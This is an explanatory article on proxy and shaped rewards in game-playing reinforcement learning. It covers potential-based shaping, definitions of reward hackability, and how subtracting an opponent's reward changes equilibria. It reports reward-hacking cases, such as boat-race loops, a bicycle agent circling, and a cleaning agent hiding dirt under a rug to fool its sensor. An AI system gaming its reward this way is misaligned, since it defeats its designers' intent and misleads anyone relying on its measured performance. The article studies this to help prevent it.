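# Proxy Rewards and Competitive Objectives in Game-Playing Agents

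## What game-playing agents are rewarded for

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. Researchers have often tested these methods on games because games have exact rules and clear winners.

An agent rarely wins early in training, so designers often reward it for more frequent events, such as scoring points, gathering resources or destroying enemies, in the hope that it will learn to win. This sometimes works, but in other cases the agent becomes very good at scoring points and hardly ever wins.

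### Reward, policy and delay

At each step the agent observes the state of play and picks an action. The rule by which it picks is its policy: a function that gives the probability of each action in each state, and in most current systems a neural network. Training changes the policy so as to raise the total reward over an episode, which usually means one complete game. Most methods count later rewards for less. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the total is

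r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number no greater than 1.

The discount factor γ strongly affects how much a late reward counts. With γ = 0.99, a victory worth 1 that arrives at the thousandth step adds about 0.00004 to the total, while a coin worth 0.01 at the first step adds more than two hundred times as much. With γ = 0.999, the same victory adds about 0.37. A designer who rewards both coins and victory therefore sets their relative weight through both the reward values and the discount factor. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) notes that agents playing old Atari video games generally perform better when they train on the discounted total, which gives them a reason not to put off scoring, even though researchers then judge them on the undiscounted total.

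Delayed rewards also make it hard to work out which action deserves the credit. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026), a survey of learning with several agents, illustrates this with chess. The player receives +1, −1 or 0 after the last move, but that move alone cannot account for a win. In a video game, the decisive choice may come thousands of steps before the reward. This is called the credit assignment problem. Learning methods get around it by using a great many games, including some wins, and making the actions that tend to precede wins more probable.

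An agent also needs an opponent. In self-play, it trains against current or past copies of itself, so its opponent is never hopelessly stronger, and it has wins to learn from as long as games reach a result. The drawback is that the best strategy changes as the opponent learns. For example, paper is the best reply to an opponent that always plays rock, but only until that opponent learns to play something else.

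### One game, several rewards

In a simple two-player strategy game, each player starts with a base. Workers dig gold, which players use to buy soldiers that kill enemy units. A player wins by destroying the other's base. If neither has won after 5,000 steps, the game ends without a winner.

A sparse reward for this game gives +1 for destroying the enemy base, −1 for losing one's own, and 0 at every other step. It matches the goal exactly, but a beginner that acts at random will almost never march an army across the map, so it may play thousands of games that give only zeros, from which it learns nothing. A shaped reward keeps the reward for victory and adds smaller ones for intermediate events, such as 0.01 for each piece of gold and 0.05 for each kill. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing the team game Dota 2, learned from a mixture of this sort. A proxy reward is any reward for something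 measurable that stands in for winning. Gold and kills are proxies whether their rewards are added to the victory reward or replace it.

A reward for collecting gold can outweigh the reward for winning. Suppose a win earns 1 and each piece of gold earns 0.01, ignoring discounting and kills. An agent that digs 40 pieces, builds an army and wins collects 1.40, while an agent that digs 150 pieces and stays behind its walls until time runs out collects 1.50. Training maximises this total, so it favours the agent that never attacks. If each piece of gold earns 0.001 instead, the winning agent collects 1.04 and the other 0.15. Early in training, a designer would have trouble telling the two reward settings apart, because the agent is learning to dig under both.

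Reward hacking occurs when an agent obtains high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, attributes many such cases to the gap between what a designer intends and what the reward function measures. For example, a household cleaning robot whose reward depends on visible clutter might hide things under the table.

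In a two-player game, each player receives its own reward. The rewards are zero-sum if they always add up to zero, so that one player gains only what the other loses. The sparse reward above is zero-sum because the winner gets +1, the loser gets −1, and both get 0 if time runs out. Rewards are general-sum if their total can vary. The reward for digging gold is general-sum, since both players can dig a lot or a little.

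Agents can have reason to compete even in a general-sum game. Maisonhaute and colleagues point out that an agent that collects a resource doesn't directly reduce the other agent's reward, but it does leave less for the other to collect. They describe a foraging task in which each of two agents is rewarded only for what it collects itself. An agent can then do better by first taking the items nearest its rival, even though the pair takes longer to clear the field. If both agents receive the same shared reward, the best plan is to split the field between them.

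A reward for kills can be zero-sum or not, depending on whether the victim is penalized. If the killer gains 0.05 and the victim loses nothing, two armies that trade casualties both gain reward. If the victim loses 0.05, the two rewards cancel. More generally, an agent can be given a relative reward, which is its own reward minus some share of its opponent's. Suppose the two players' own rewards are a and b. If each subtracts all of the other's reward, they receive a − b and b − a, which sum to zero. If each subtracts half, the sum is (a + b)/2, which still varies, so the players can still increase their total reward together.

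"Zero-sum" therefore describes a set of rewards more accurately than it describes a game. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, defines the term by the case where one player's win (+1) is the other's loss (−1), and lists the strategy game StarCraft as non-zero-sum. That may be fair for a match among several players. But a two-player match that rewards only the result is zero-sum by the book's own definition, and it becomes general-sum if the players are also rewarded for collecting minerals.

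### From piece counts to the Atari score

Proxies for winning are older than reinforcement learning. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) starts with an ideal function that assigns +1 to every won position, 0 to every drawn position and −1 to every lost position. A machine with that function would only have to look one move ahead, but nobody can compute it for chess. Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible continuations from the opening position, so a machine that calculated one per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years.

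The paper therefore substitutes an approximate evaluation that gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and mobility. The king counts for 200 so that no material gain can outweigh checkmate. Shannon wrote that such principles have only "a kind of statistical validity" and that probably all of them are contradicted by particular positions. The count is also meaningless in the middle of an exchange, because a player who has just taken a queen may lose their own on the next move.

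The first chess proxy was zero-sum because every term in the formula is White's pieces minus Black's, so whatever raises White's score lowers Black's by the same amount. Shannon's design uses this score to compare positions at the end of a short look-ahead and pick the most promising. It never adds the scores up over a game, so the score was not yet a reward. An agent rewarded at every move for being a queen ahead would have an incentive to stay a queen ahead for as long as possible. Shannon's design creates no such incentive, though it also creates no particular incentive to finish the game.

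Arthur Samuel ran into this difficulty with a checkers program at IBM. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) gives the example of two kings against one, which is nearly always a win. Once the program had stored all these positions as wins, every available move led to a win, and the program had no way to identify the most direct one. Samuel reduced the magnitude of the score slightly for each move of look-ahead, so that the program preferred near wins to distant ones and, when losing, delayed defeat. A discount factor has the same effect.

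Samuel explained that the program needed a proxy because it could not look far enough ahead to judge moves only by whether it was still in the game. It counted pieces instead, and when its search found no difference in pieces, it used positional advantages. The program could adjust its play through experience, including games against itself, but Samuel fixed by hand the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good. If that rule were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would make it better at giving pieces away, because learning improves play only by the measure the program has.

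*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by self-play without a proxy reward. It received a reward only at the end of each game, based on who had won and whether the win was a gammon, which counts double. After every move, the network forecast the outcome. Training adjusted the forecast for each position towards the forecast for the next one, and the final forecast towards the actual result. Over many games, this passed information about winning back from the end of the game towards the opening.

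The network started from random weights and played very badly at first. Its early games often lasted several hundred or even several thousand steps, while games between people usually take 50 to 60. After 200,000 games, the best network given only the raw board played at a strong intermediate level, about equal to an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games. A later version, with hand-designed features added to its input but not to its reward, lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

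So a sparse reward can be enough. But backgammon is well suited to one because the dice keep the pieces moving round the board, and even random play eventually produces a winner. The strategy game has no similar mechanism to move soldiers towards the enemy base.

Researchers returned to proxy rewards with video games, mostly for convenience. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced a platform that connects learning programs to hundreds of Atari 2600 games, and reported results on more than 55 of them. The aim was to test a single agent across many different games, which required a reward that all the games could supply, and the score was the obvious candidate. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which used the platform, explains that after each action the software finds the score by inspecting the screen and the console's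 memory, then converts it into a reward.

Machado and colleagues call score a natural measure of performance, but they note that in some games an agent can maximise it by getting stuck in a loop of small rewards and ignoring what human players would regard as the point of the game. The boat race CoastRunners later became the standard example. Many agents do not train on the real score, because point values differ so much between games that designers rescale them. DQN, the first program to reach human level in a large fraction of the Atari games, kept only the sign of each reward, so a ten-point target and a thousand-point bonus counted the same. This clipped reward is a proxy for the score, which is itself a proxy for playing well. A typical arcade score also subtracts nothing, unlike Shannon's formula, which subtracted the opponent's pieces.

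### Two questions that overlap

When does maximising the stand-in produce winning play? And what happens to strategy when an opponent's loss counts as one's own gain?

Victory in a two-sided game is zero-sum, while gold and score usually are not. A designer who replaces victory with gold therefore changes the agent's goal and, perhaps without noticing, the kind of game the two sides are playing. Suppose both players in the strategy game are rewarded only for gold. They may do best by leaving each other alone and digging until time runs out. Under the victory reward, the same truce is worth 0 to each of them, and a player strong enough to break it gains by doing so.

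Subtracting the opponent's gold puts the players' rewards back in conflict, but it doesn't make gold a better guide to victory, since a player can lead in gold all game and still lose the base. The same is true of material in chess, where a player can be a queen ahead and about to be checkmated.

### Measuring aggressiveness

Claims about the effect of competitive rewards are often about aggressiveness, meaning how readily an agent attacks, obstructs or takes risks against opponents. Studies have no common measure of aggressiveness. Depending on the game, they may measure the share of actions that are attacks, the number of kills or collisions, or the length of the game.

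An agent can score high on one of these measures and low on another. In the strategy game, a player that sends soldiers forward one at a time has a high attack rate but few kills, while a player that waits behind its walls and shoots whatever arrives may have many kills and an attack rate near zero. Kills also rise when the opponent is weak or reckless. Collisions in a racing game can come from deliberate blocking or from bad steering, and an agent still learning to steer will collide often whatever its reward.

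Game length is the hardest measure to interpret. Maisonhaute and colleagues cite an experiment by Tampuu and colleagues (2017) with two agents playing Pong, the table-tennis video game. Under fully competitive rewards, the agents learned angled shots off the walls and the ball touched the paddles fewer times per point than under other rewards, so short rallies there reflected attacking play. In backgammon, Tesauro found that competent games are far shorter than random ones, because competent players know how to finish. Machado and colleagues observe that in many Atari games, episodes instead get longer as agents get better, which makes sense where play ends with the loss of the last life. A shorter game can thus be evidence of attack, skill or incompetence. To tell which, an experimenter has to compare agents in the same game against opponents of similar strength, and preferably count attacks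 directly as well as measuring game length.

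## Theory: when in-game rewards leave the best way to play unchanged

Extra rewards can speed up learning, but they can also change which way of playing earns the most. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 with an agent learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Klassen (2016) gives a numerical example in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Suppose every step costs 1 point and every step towards the goal earns an extra 3. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back costs 1, so the agent gains 1 point each time it rides forward and back.

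The fix is to subtract 3 points for every step back. A round trip then loses the agent 2 points, as it did before the rewards were added. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turned this fix into a general rule in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

### The theorem and its proof

The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which should be higher in more promising positions. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra payment of

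F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of its ordinary reward, where γ is the discount factor. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns a higher expected total. Ng and colleagues proved that every policy that is optimal with the extra payments is also optimal without them, and vice versa. This holds for any potential, including a badly chosen one.

To see why, suppose the agent starts in state s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and so on to sₙ. The first extra payment is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The next is γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and because it comes one step later, discounting turns it into γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The term γΦ(s₁) now appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The same happens to every potential between the first and the last, and the extra payments add up to

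γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because it doesn't choose where it starts. If play goes on forever, γⁿΦ(sₙ) approaches zero, provided that γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded. If play ends, the designer can remove this term by setting the potential of every final state to zero. In both cases the agent receives −Φ(s₀) in extra reward whatever it does. This shifts every policy's total by the same amount, so the ranking of all policies stays the same.

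The γ in the formula has to be the discount factor that the agent trains with. Designers often leave it out and reward the agent with the change in score, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). With γ = 0.99, the same algebra then leaves a remainder, and the agent in effect receives 1% of a state's potential for every step it spends there. For example, a chess program whose score counts material would get a small reward at every move for being a queen ahead.

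### Final states

The potential must be zero in every state where play stops, including those where time runs out. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits from the same state. One exit gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. If the starting state has potential 0 and γ is 0.99, shaping makes the first exit worth 109.9 and the second 990, so the agent learns to prefer the exit with no reward. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the potential of the second-to-last state then stays in the sum.

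In the strategy game from the previous section, with a reward of 0.01 for each piece of gold dug, an agent that dug 150 pieces and never attacked scored higher than one that dug 40 and won. Suppose the designer instead sets the potential at 0.01 for each piece of gold in hand. Ignoring discounting, the winner gains 0.40 while digging, loses 0.40 when it spends the gold on soldiers, and ends with 1 for its victory. The hoarder gains 1.50 while digging but loses all of it on the last step, when the potential drops to zero, so it ends with nothing. If the designer forgets this deduction, the hoarder keeps its 1.50 and again scores higher than the winner.

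### A loop that pays better than finishing

In an invented racing game, an agent can circle a group of targets beside the track forever, collecting 3 points every 20 steps. Driving to the finish takes 100 steps, earns a single bonus and ends the game. How large must the bonus be to draw the agent away from the targets?

With γ = 0.99, a payment 20 steps away counts for 0.99²⁰, or about 0.818, of its face value. A payment 40 steps away counts for 0.818², and so on. Circling forever is therefore worth

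3 × (0.818 + 0.818² + 0.818³ + …) = 3 × 0.818 / (1 − 0.818) ≈ 13.5

The finishing bonus is 100 steps away, so it counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366, of its face value. Finishing is the better choice only if the bonus exceeds 13.5 / 0.366, or about 37 points. If the bonus is 30 points, ten times the reward for a lap, a well-trained agent will never finish. It also won't circle for a while and then leave, because it faces the same choice with the same numbers after each lap.

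The problem gets worse as the agent becomes more patient. With γ = 0.999, the loop is worth about 148 and the bonus has to exceed 164. With no discounting, the loop is worth more than any bonus.

Potential-based rewards cannot create such a loop. Suppose the potential is 3 in the state just after the agent hits the targets and 0 everywhere else. The agent gains 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 when it enters that state. It loses 3 when it leaves one step later, which discounting reduces to 2.97, so the lap adds a net reward of zero.

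An agent can still receive some shaping reward in a loop. If a state has potential −10, an agent that stays there receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10 over an endless future. But an agent that moves straight to a final state receives the full 10 at once, so staying gives no advantage. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states the general point that single steps around a cycle can carry positive rewards, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

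### Common rewards that break the condition

Many game rewards add points for a gain but subtract nothing when the gain is reversed. A reward for collecting gold, for example, usually isn't taken back when the player spends the gold, and OpenAI Five's wasn't. An agent can then increase its total reward by earning and spending as much gold as possible, whether or not the purchases help it win.

Rewarding damage causes a similar problem when the damage can heal. If the agent earns points for wounding an enemy and loses none when the enemy recovers, it can keep earning points by wounding the same enemy repeatedly, as the regenerating shields of some StarCraft II units allow. Targets that reappear have the same effect, and they sustain the loop in the racing game. In each case, the designer could restore the guarantee by basing the potential on the current state of play, such as the enemy's present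 health or the number of targets now down. The agent would then lose the corresponding reward whenever the enemy healed or a target returned.

The theorem also covers a reward for all the gold ever dug, spent or not, provided the running total is part of the state and serves as the potential. This total never falls during play, so the agent loses all of the added reward on the last step. A discount factor below 1 shrinks that loss when viewed from early in the game, but it also shrinks the later gains that the loss cancels, and the sum is still the same for every policy.

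One-time bonuses are safer than repeatable ones. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a bonus given once for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate, though it can still change which strategy an agent prefers. Suppose the strategy game gives a one-time bonus of 0.3 for building a tower, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1. An agent would build the tower even if doing so turned up to 15 wins in every hundred games into losses. A bonus at every step is riskier in games that end, because it gives the agent a reason to delay the ending.

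Ng and colleagues also showed that if the extra rewards don't have the potential-based form, there is some game in which they change the best policy. For example, suppose the extra rewards on two routes to the end of a game differ by 2 points, and the route with the lower extra rewards is given a real reward of 1. That route is better by 1 point under the real reward, but worse by 1 point once the extra rewards are included. The designer's own game may not contain such a pair of routes, so an ordinary bonus for kills may do no harm, but the designer has to find that out without the theorem.

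### When a proxy is hackable

Potential-based shaping keeps the victory reward and adds to it. Designers also write rewards that replace victory or outweigh it, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to train on those. Let J₁(π) be the expected total that policy π earns under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected total under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

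J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

An agent could switch from π′ to π and improve its proxy score while getting worse at the real task. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Cleaning each room is truly worth 1 point. If the owner rewards only cleaning the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, although it is worth less. If the owner rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because cleaning the kitchen alone is never worth more than cleaning either rewarded room.

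The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, one day in ten, earns an average of 0.1 under both rewards. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, even though the second earns more true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that when the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. The proof relies on a policy's expected total being a weighted sum, in which the reward for each action in each state is multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, counted with discounting. Policies can therefore be drawn as points on a map, where each reward has straight contour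 lines joining policies with equal totals. If the two sets of lines cross, then from any point inside the map, some direction leads uphill on one reward and downhill on the other. There is no such direction only if the lines are parallel and both rewards rise the same way.

It doesn't help to consider only policies that are close to the best under the proxy, or only policies that rarely act at random. If policies are plotted as points on a map, both groups still cover an area. With a finite list of policies, the designer can sometimes find a proxy that misranks only policies outside the list. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original statement of this result by adding that the policies must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay level, so a proxy that separates the policies at all either agrees with the true ranking or reverses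 it. The correction matters little for neural networks, whose policies normally vary continuously.

A hand-written reward for gold or kills almost never ranks all policies exactly as victory does, so it is almost always hackable. Adding potential-based rewards to the victory reward does not make it hackable, because they do not change the ranking of policies.

However, a hackable proxy does not necessarily lead to hacking, and Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". In the strategy game with a reward of only 0.001 per piece of gold, an agent that wins half its games, loses the other half and digs 40 pieces averages 0.04. An agent that wins 45%, loses 55% and digs 200 pieces averages 0.10. The weaker player scores higher on the proxy, so the pair is hackable. But an agent good enough to win every game would earn most of its reward by winning. At worst, it might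 dig longer than necessary before attacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under an existing reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to a game designer's worry that training will produce something worse than what was there before. It also requires more knowledge, because the designer has to know what the best policy under the proxy would do.

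Adding potential-based payments to a bad proxy does not repair it. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained an agent on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt. The agent could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and the sensor that supplied its reward could not detect dirt under a rug. Osei added potential-based payments for moving closer to the agent's next objective, either a patch of dirt or, if it was already carrying some, the bin. The trained agent scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor but delivered no dirt to the bin. Osei trained on a single layout, so the experiment demonstrates the failure but does not measure how often it happens. As the theorem predicts, hiding dirt was still among the best ways to earn reward from the sensor after the payments were added.

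### Several players

With more than one player there is usually no single best policy, because each player's best policy depends on what the others do. The usual replacement is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Two research groups independently extended the theorem to this case. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that adding potential-based rewards leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the same result when each player has its own potential, and showed that other forms of added reward can change the equilibria.

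The proof carries over because the cancellation works for any sequence of states, whoever caused it. When the other players' policies are fixed, the values of one player's options all shift by the same amount, so that player's best replies stay the same. If this is true for every player, the equilibria stay the same too.

Potential-based payments keep the players' interests opposed in games that only one side can win. Suppose each player in the strategy game receives such payments for its own gold. The two players' rewards no longer cancel at each step, since both can dig at once. But over a complete game, each player's total reward is its result minus a fixed number, so one can still gain only at the other's expense, whereas an ordinary reward for gold would let both gain.

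The condition on final states also applies here. Grześ showed that a large enough potential on a bad final outcome can create a new equilibrium in which the players head for that outcome together.

### Effects on learning

The theorem describes the best possible play, but agents in training are usually far from it. Many learning methods estimate how much total reward will follow from each action in each state, and correct these estimates with experience. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that a learner with potential-based shaping rewards makes the same corrections as a learner without them whose estimates start at the potential instead of at zero. Shaping therefore amounts to a first guess about which positions are good. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence holds for estimates stored in a table, with actions chosen by comparing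 estimates within a state, and may not hold for neural networks.

The ideal first guess is the true value of each state under optimal play. If the potential equals that value, an agent can pick the best action by looking only at its immediate reward. Like Shannon's ideal chess function, these values can't be obtained in practice for an interesting game, so designers approximate them. In one experiment Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid on which its moves succeed 80% of the time. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gives a rough estimate of the steps remaining, and the potential is the negative of that estimate.

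A poor guess slows down a single learner, which can still correct it with enough experience. With several learners, a poor guess can change which strategies they settle on. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe option, which gives a reward of 9, and a gamble. In the gamble, both agents pick one of two actions, and they receive 10 if they match and lose 10 if they don't. Taking the safe option is an equilibrium, and so is matching in the gamble.

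Without shaping, the agents settled on matching in 72% of 100 training runs. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100%. With a potential that favoured mismatching, the agents always settled on the safe option. They did so after about 10,000 games, compared with 29,000 for unshaped agents, so learning faster did not mean reaching a better result. They did not learn to mismatch, which is not an equilibrium. But when Devlin and Kudenko switched to plain bonuses, including 30 points for reaching the mismatched state, the agents learned to mismatch despite the loss.

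Some newer methods learn the extra rewards during training instead of having a designer write them. In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) fitted a reward function to rankings of past games and used it in place of the sparse reward. They proved that each player's best replies stay the same if the learned reward ranks all possible courses of play exactly as the original does and nothing in the game happens by chance. When chance is involved, a player needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, and a ranking gives only their order. A reward learned from limited data may also get the ranking wrong. In their pathfinding tests on a grid, agents that explored too little repeatedly moved back and forth, and the learned reward then reinforced this behavior. More exploration reduced the problem.

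In a two-player zero-sum game, the choice between equilibria matters less for results, because they all give a given player the same expected payoff, but they can still differ in style. If an early attack and a patient defence are both equilibrium strategies, potential-based rewards for territory or kills could lead self-play to one rather than the other. Two agents trained with the same reward for winning could then differ in aggressiveness simply because their designers chose different potentials.

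## Theory: what making rewards zero-sum does to the best strategy

Potential-based rewards leave a game's equilibria unchanged, but subtracting the opponent's reward usually changes them. Designers who subtract it, as OpenAI did for OpenAI Five, normally want agents to compete harder. Whether that means attacking more depends on the game.

### Subtracting the opponent's reward

Let u be the reward an agent earns in the game and v the reward its opponent earns. Under relative rewards, the agent trains on u − αv and the opponent on v − αu, where α is the share that each subtracts. The two add up to

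(1 − α)(u + v)

This total shrinks as α rises and is always zero at α = 1. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, note that this holds for every two-player game, including those in which both sides could have done well.

*Competitive Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Thinking* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2019) scales the formula differently, multiplying an agent's own reward by 1 − α before subtracting α times the average reward of the others. With two players, this version is zero-sum at α = 0.5, and above 0.5 an agent gives more weight to its opponent's losses than to its own gains. Readers therefore need the formula to interpret a published value of α.

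The subtraction has no effect on strategy if the rewards already add up to zero, because then v = −u and u − αv equals (1 + α)u, which is the old reward on a larger scale. It also has no effect if neither player can influence what the other earns. Two players who dig in separate mines and cannot reach each other should dig as before, even at α = 1, because each is subtracting a number it cannot change. Hargreaves Heap and Seven give the general rule that adding a term which depends only on the opponent's action leaves a player's best replies unchanged.

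### Farming or fighting

Suppose two players simultaneously choose whether to farm or fight. If both farm, each earns 4. If both fight, each earns 1. If one fights and the other farms, the fighter earns 3 and the farmer earns 0. The table gives one player's relative reward.

| Agent's choice | Opponent's choice | Own reward | Opponent's reward | Relative reward | At α = 0.1 | At α = 0.5 | At α = 1 |
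|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | Farm | 4 | 4 | 4 − 4α | 3.6 | 2 | 0 |
| Fight | Farm | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Farm | Fight | 0 | 3 | −3α | −0.3 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Fight | Fight | 1 | 1 | 1 − α | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

At α = 0, mutual farming and mutual fighting are both equilibria. The best reply to a farmer is to farm, which earns 4 instead of 3, and the best reply to a fighter is to fight, which earns 1 instead of 0.

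When α rises above 0.25, fighting becomes the better choice against a farmer, because 3 then exceeds 4 − 4α. Against a fighter, fighting is better for every α from 0 upwards, because 1 − α always exceeds −3α. Above α = 0.25, then, fighting is better whatever the other player does, and mutual farming is no longer an equilibrium.

Smaller values of α also matter, because a player is rarely certain what the other will do. Suppose the opponent farms with probability p. At α = 0, farming earns 4p on average and fighting earns 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so farming is better if p is above one half. This threshold rises to two thirds at α = 0.1 and seven eighths at α = 0.2. An agent that starts training against a random opponent could therefore learn to fight even when α is well below 0.25.

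At α = 1, two farmers playing each other both receive a relative reward of 0, and so do two fighters. The fighters have each given up 3 units of harvest, but their training reward doesn't reflect this loss.

The threshold of 0.25 depends on the payoffs in the game. If attacking a farmer earned only 1, fighting would not become the better reply to farming until α exceeded 0.75.

### Firms that compete for relative profit

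Economists have studied the same change of objective in markets. In a Cournot duopoly, two firms sell the same product and choose their outputs, q₁ and q₂, at the same time. The price is a − Q, where Q is their combined output, and each unit costs c to make. The first firm's profit is therefore

q₁(a − c − q₁ − q₂)

If the other firm's output stays fixed, this profit is highest where a − c − 2q₁ − q₂ = 0. The second firm faces the same condition with the outputs swapped, so in equilibrium both produce (a − c)/3 and earn (a − c)²/9. With a = 15 and c = 3, for example, each firm makes 4 units, the price is 7 and each earns 16.

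A firm that cares only about the difference between the two profits maximises

(q₁ − q₂)(a − c − q₁ − q₂)

This expands to (a − c)q₁ − q₁² minus the same expression in q₂. The q₁ terms don't involve q₂, so the firm's best output is (a − c)/2 whatever its rival does. If both firms choose this output, they produce a − c in total, the price falls to c, and profits are zero. In the example, each firm makes 6 units and sells them at cost.

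For a share α between 0 and 1, each firm produces (a − c)/(3 − α). In the example, each firm's output rises from 4 at α = 0 to 4.8 at α = 0.5 and 6 at α = 1. The market has no threshold like the one in the farming game, because firms can adjust their output by small amounts, while a player in that game has only two choices.

*Contest vs. Competition in Cournot Duopoly* (Amir, Evstigneev and Zhitlukhin, 2025) describes how the owner of two plants might produce this result by accident. The owner wants high profits and offers a fixed bonus to the manager whose plant earns more. Each manager's only safe strategy is to produce half the output at which the price equals the cost, and the owner makes no profit. The damage is smaller when the plants make different products. If each plant's output lowers the other's price half as much as it lowers its own, the contest reduces profit by about 22%. If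 the products don't compete, the contest doesn't reduce profit, as with the separate mines.

Relative profit can also become the effective goal through selection, without anyone choosing it. Schaffer (1989) makes this argument in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* about markets in which firms are large enough to affect prices. In the example, if one firm raises its output from 4 to 6 while its rival stays at 4, the price drops to 5 and profits fall from 16 each to 12 for the larger firm and 8 for the smaller. Schaffer calls such behaviour "spiteful" and points out that the spiteful firm is less likely to survive than before but more likely than its competitors. If the rival responds by cutting its output to 3, its best reply, the larger firm's profit rises to 18, more than the original 16.

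*The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega Redondo, 1996) reached the zero-profit outcome with firms that copy whichever competitor is doing best and occasionally experiment. While the price is above cost, the firm with the larger output earns more, so the others copy it and output grows. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extended the result to other games, including games where players share a common resource. Training that keeps whichever agent outscored its opponent would put similar pressure on game players, even if each agent's reward were only its own score.

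Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) proved in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that the theory behind the copying result fails if the firms' costs differ even slightly. In their experiments with people, however, the zero-profit outcome still predicted behaviour well. Caring about relative payoffs also does not always make both sides poorer. Hargreaves Heap and Seven constructed a game with three actions per player in which two players who each guard against falling behind earn 5.95 apiece, compared with 5.75 apiece at the ordinary equilibrium.

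### Sabotage in tournaments

Under relative rewards, a player can improve its position by doing better or by making its rival do worse. Economists call making a rival do worse sabotage when the player does it deliberately and gives something up to do it. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) examined sabotage among workers paid according to how they compare with colleagues, and argued that employers should narrow pay differences within such groups.

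*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of this research, sets out the calculation. Sabotage is worthwhile as long as the extra chance of winning, multiplied by the gap between the winner's and the loser's prize, exceeds what the saboteur gives up. Suppose that in the strategy game with gold and soldiers, a raid on the enemy's workers raises an agent's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. With rewards of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the gap is 2 and the raid is worth 0.10. If raiding also means digging less gold, which lowers the agent's reward by 0.15, the agent should not raid. If the designer doubles the rewards for winning and losing, the raid is worth 0.20 and the agent should raid. An agent that receives no reward for gold has no such loss to weigh, so it should raid whenever raiding improves its chance of winning more than the alternatives would.

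Narrowing the gap also has a price, since it weakens the incentive to work hard as well as the incentive to sabotage.

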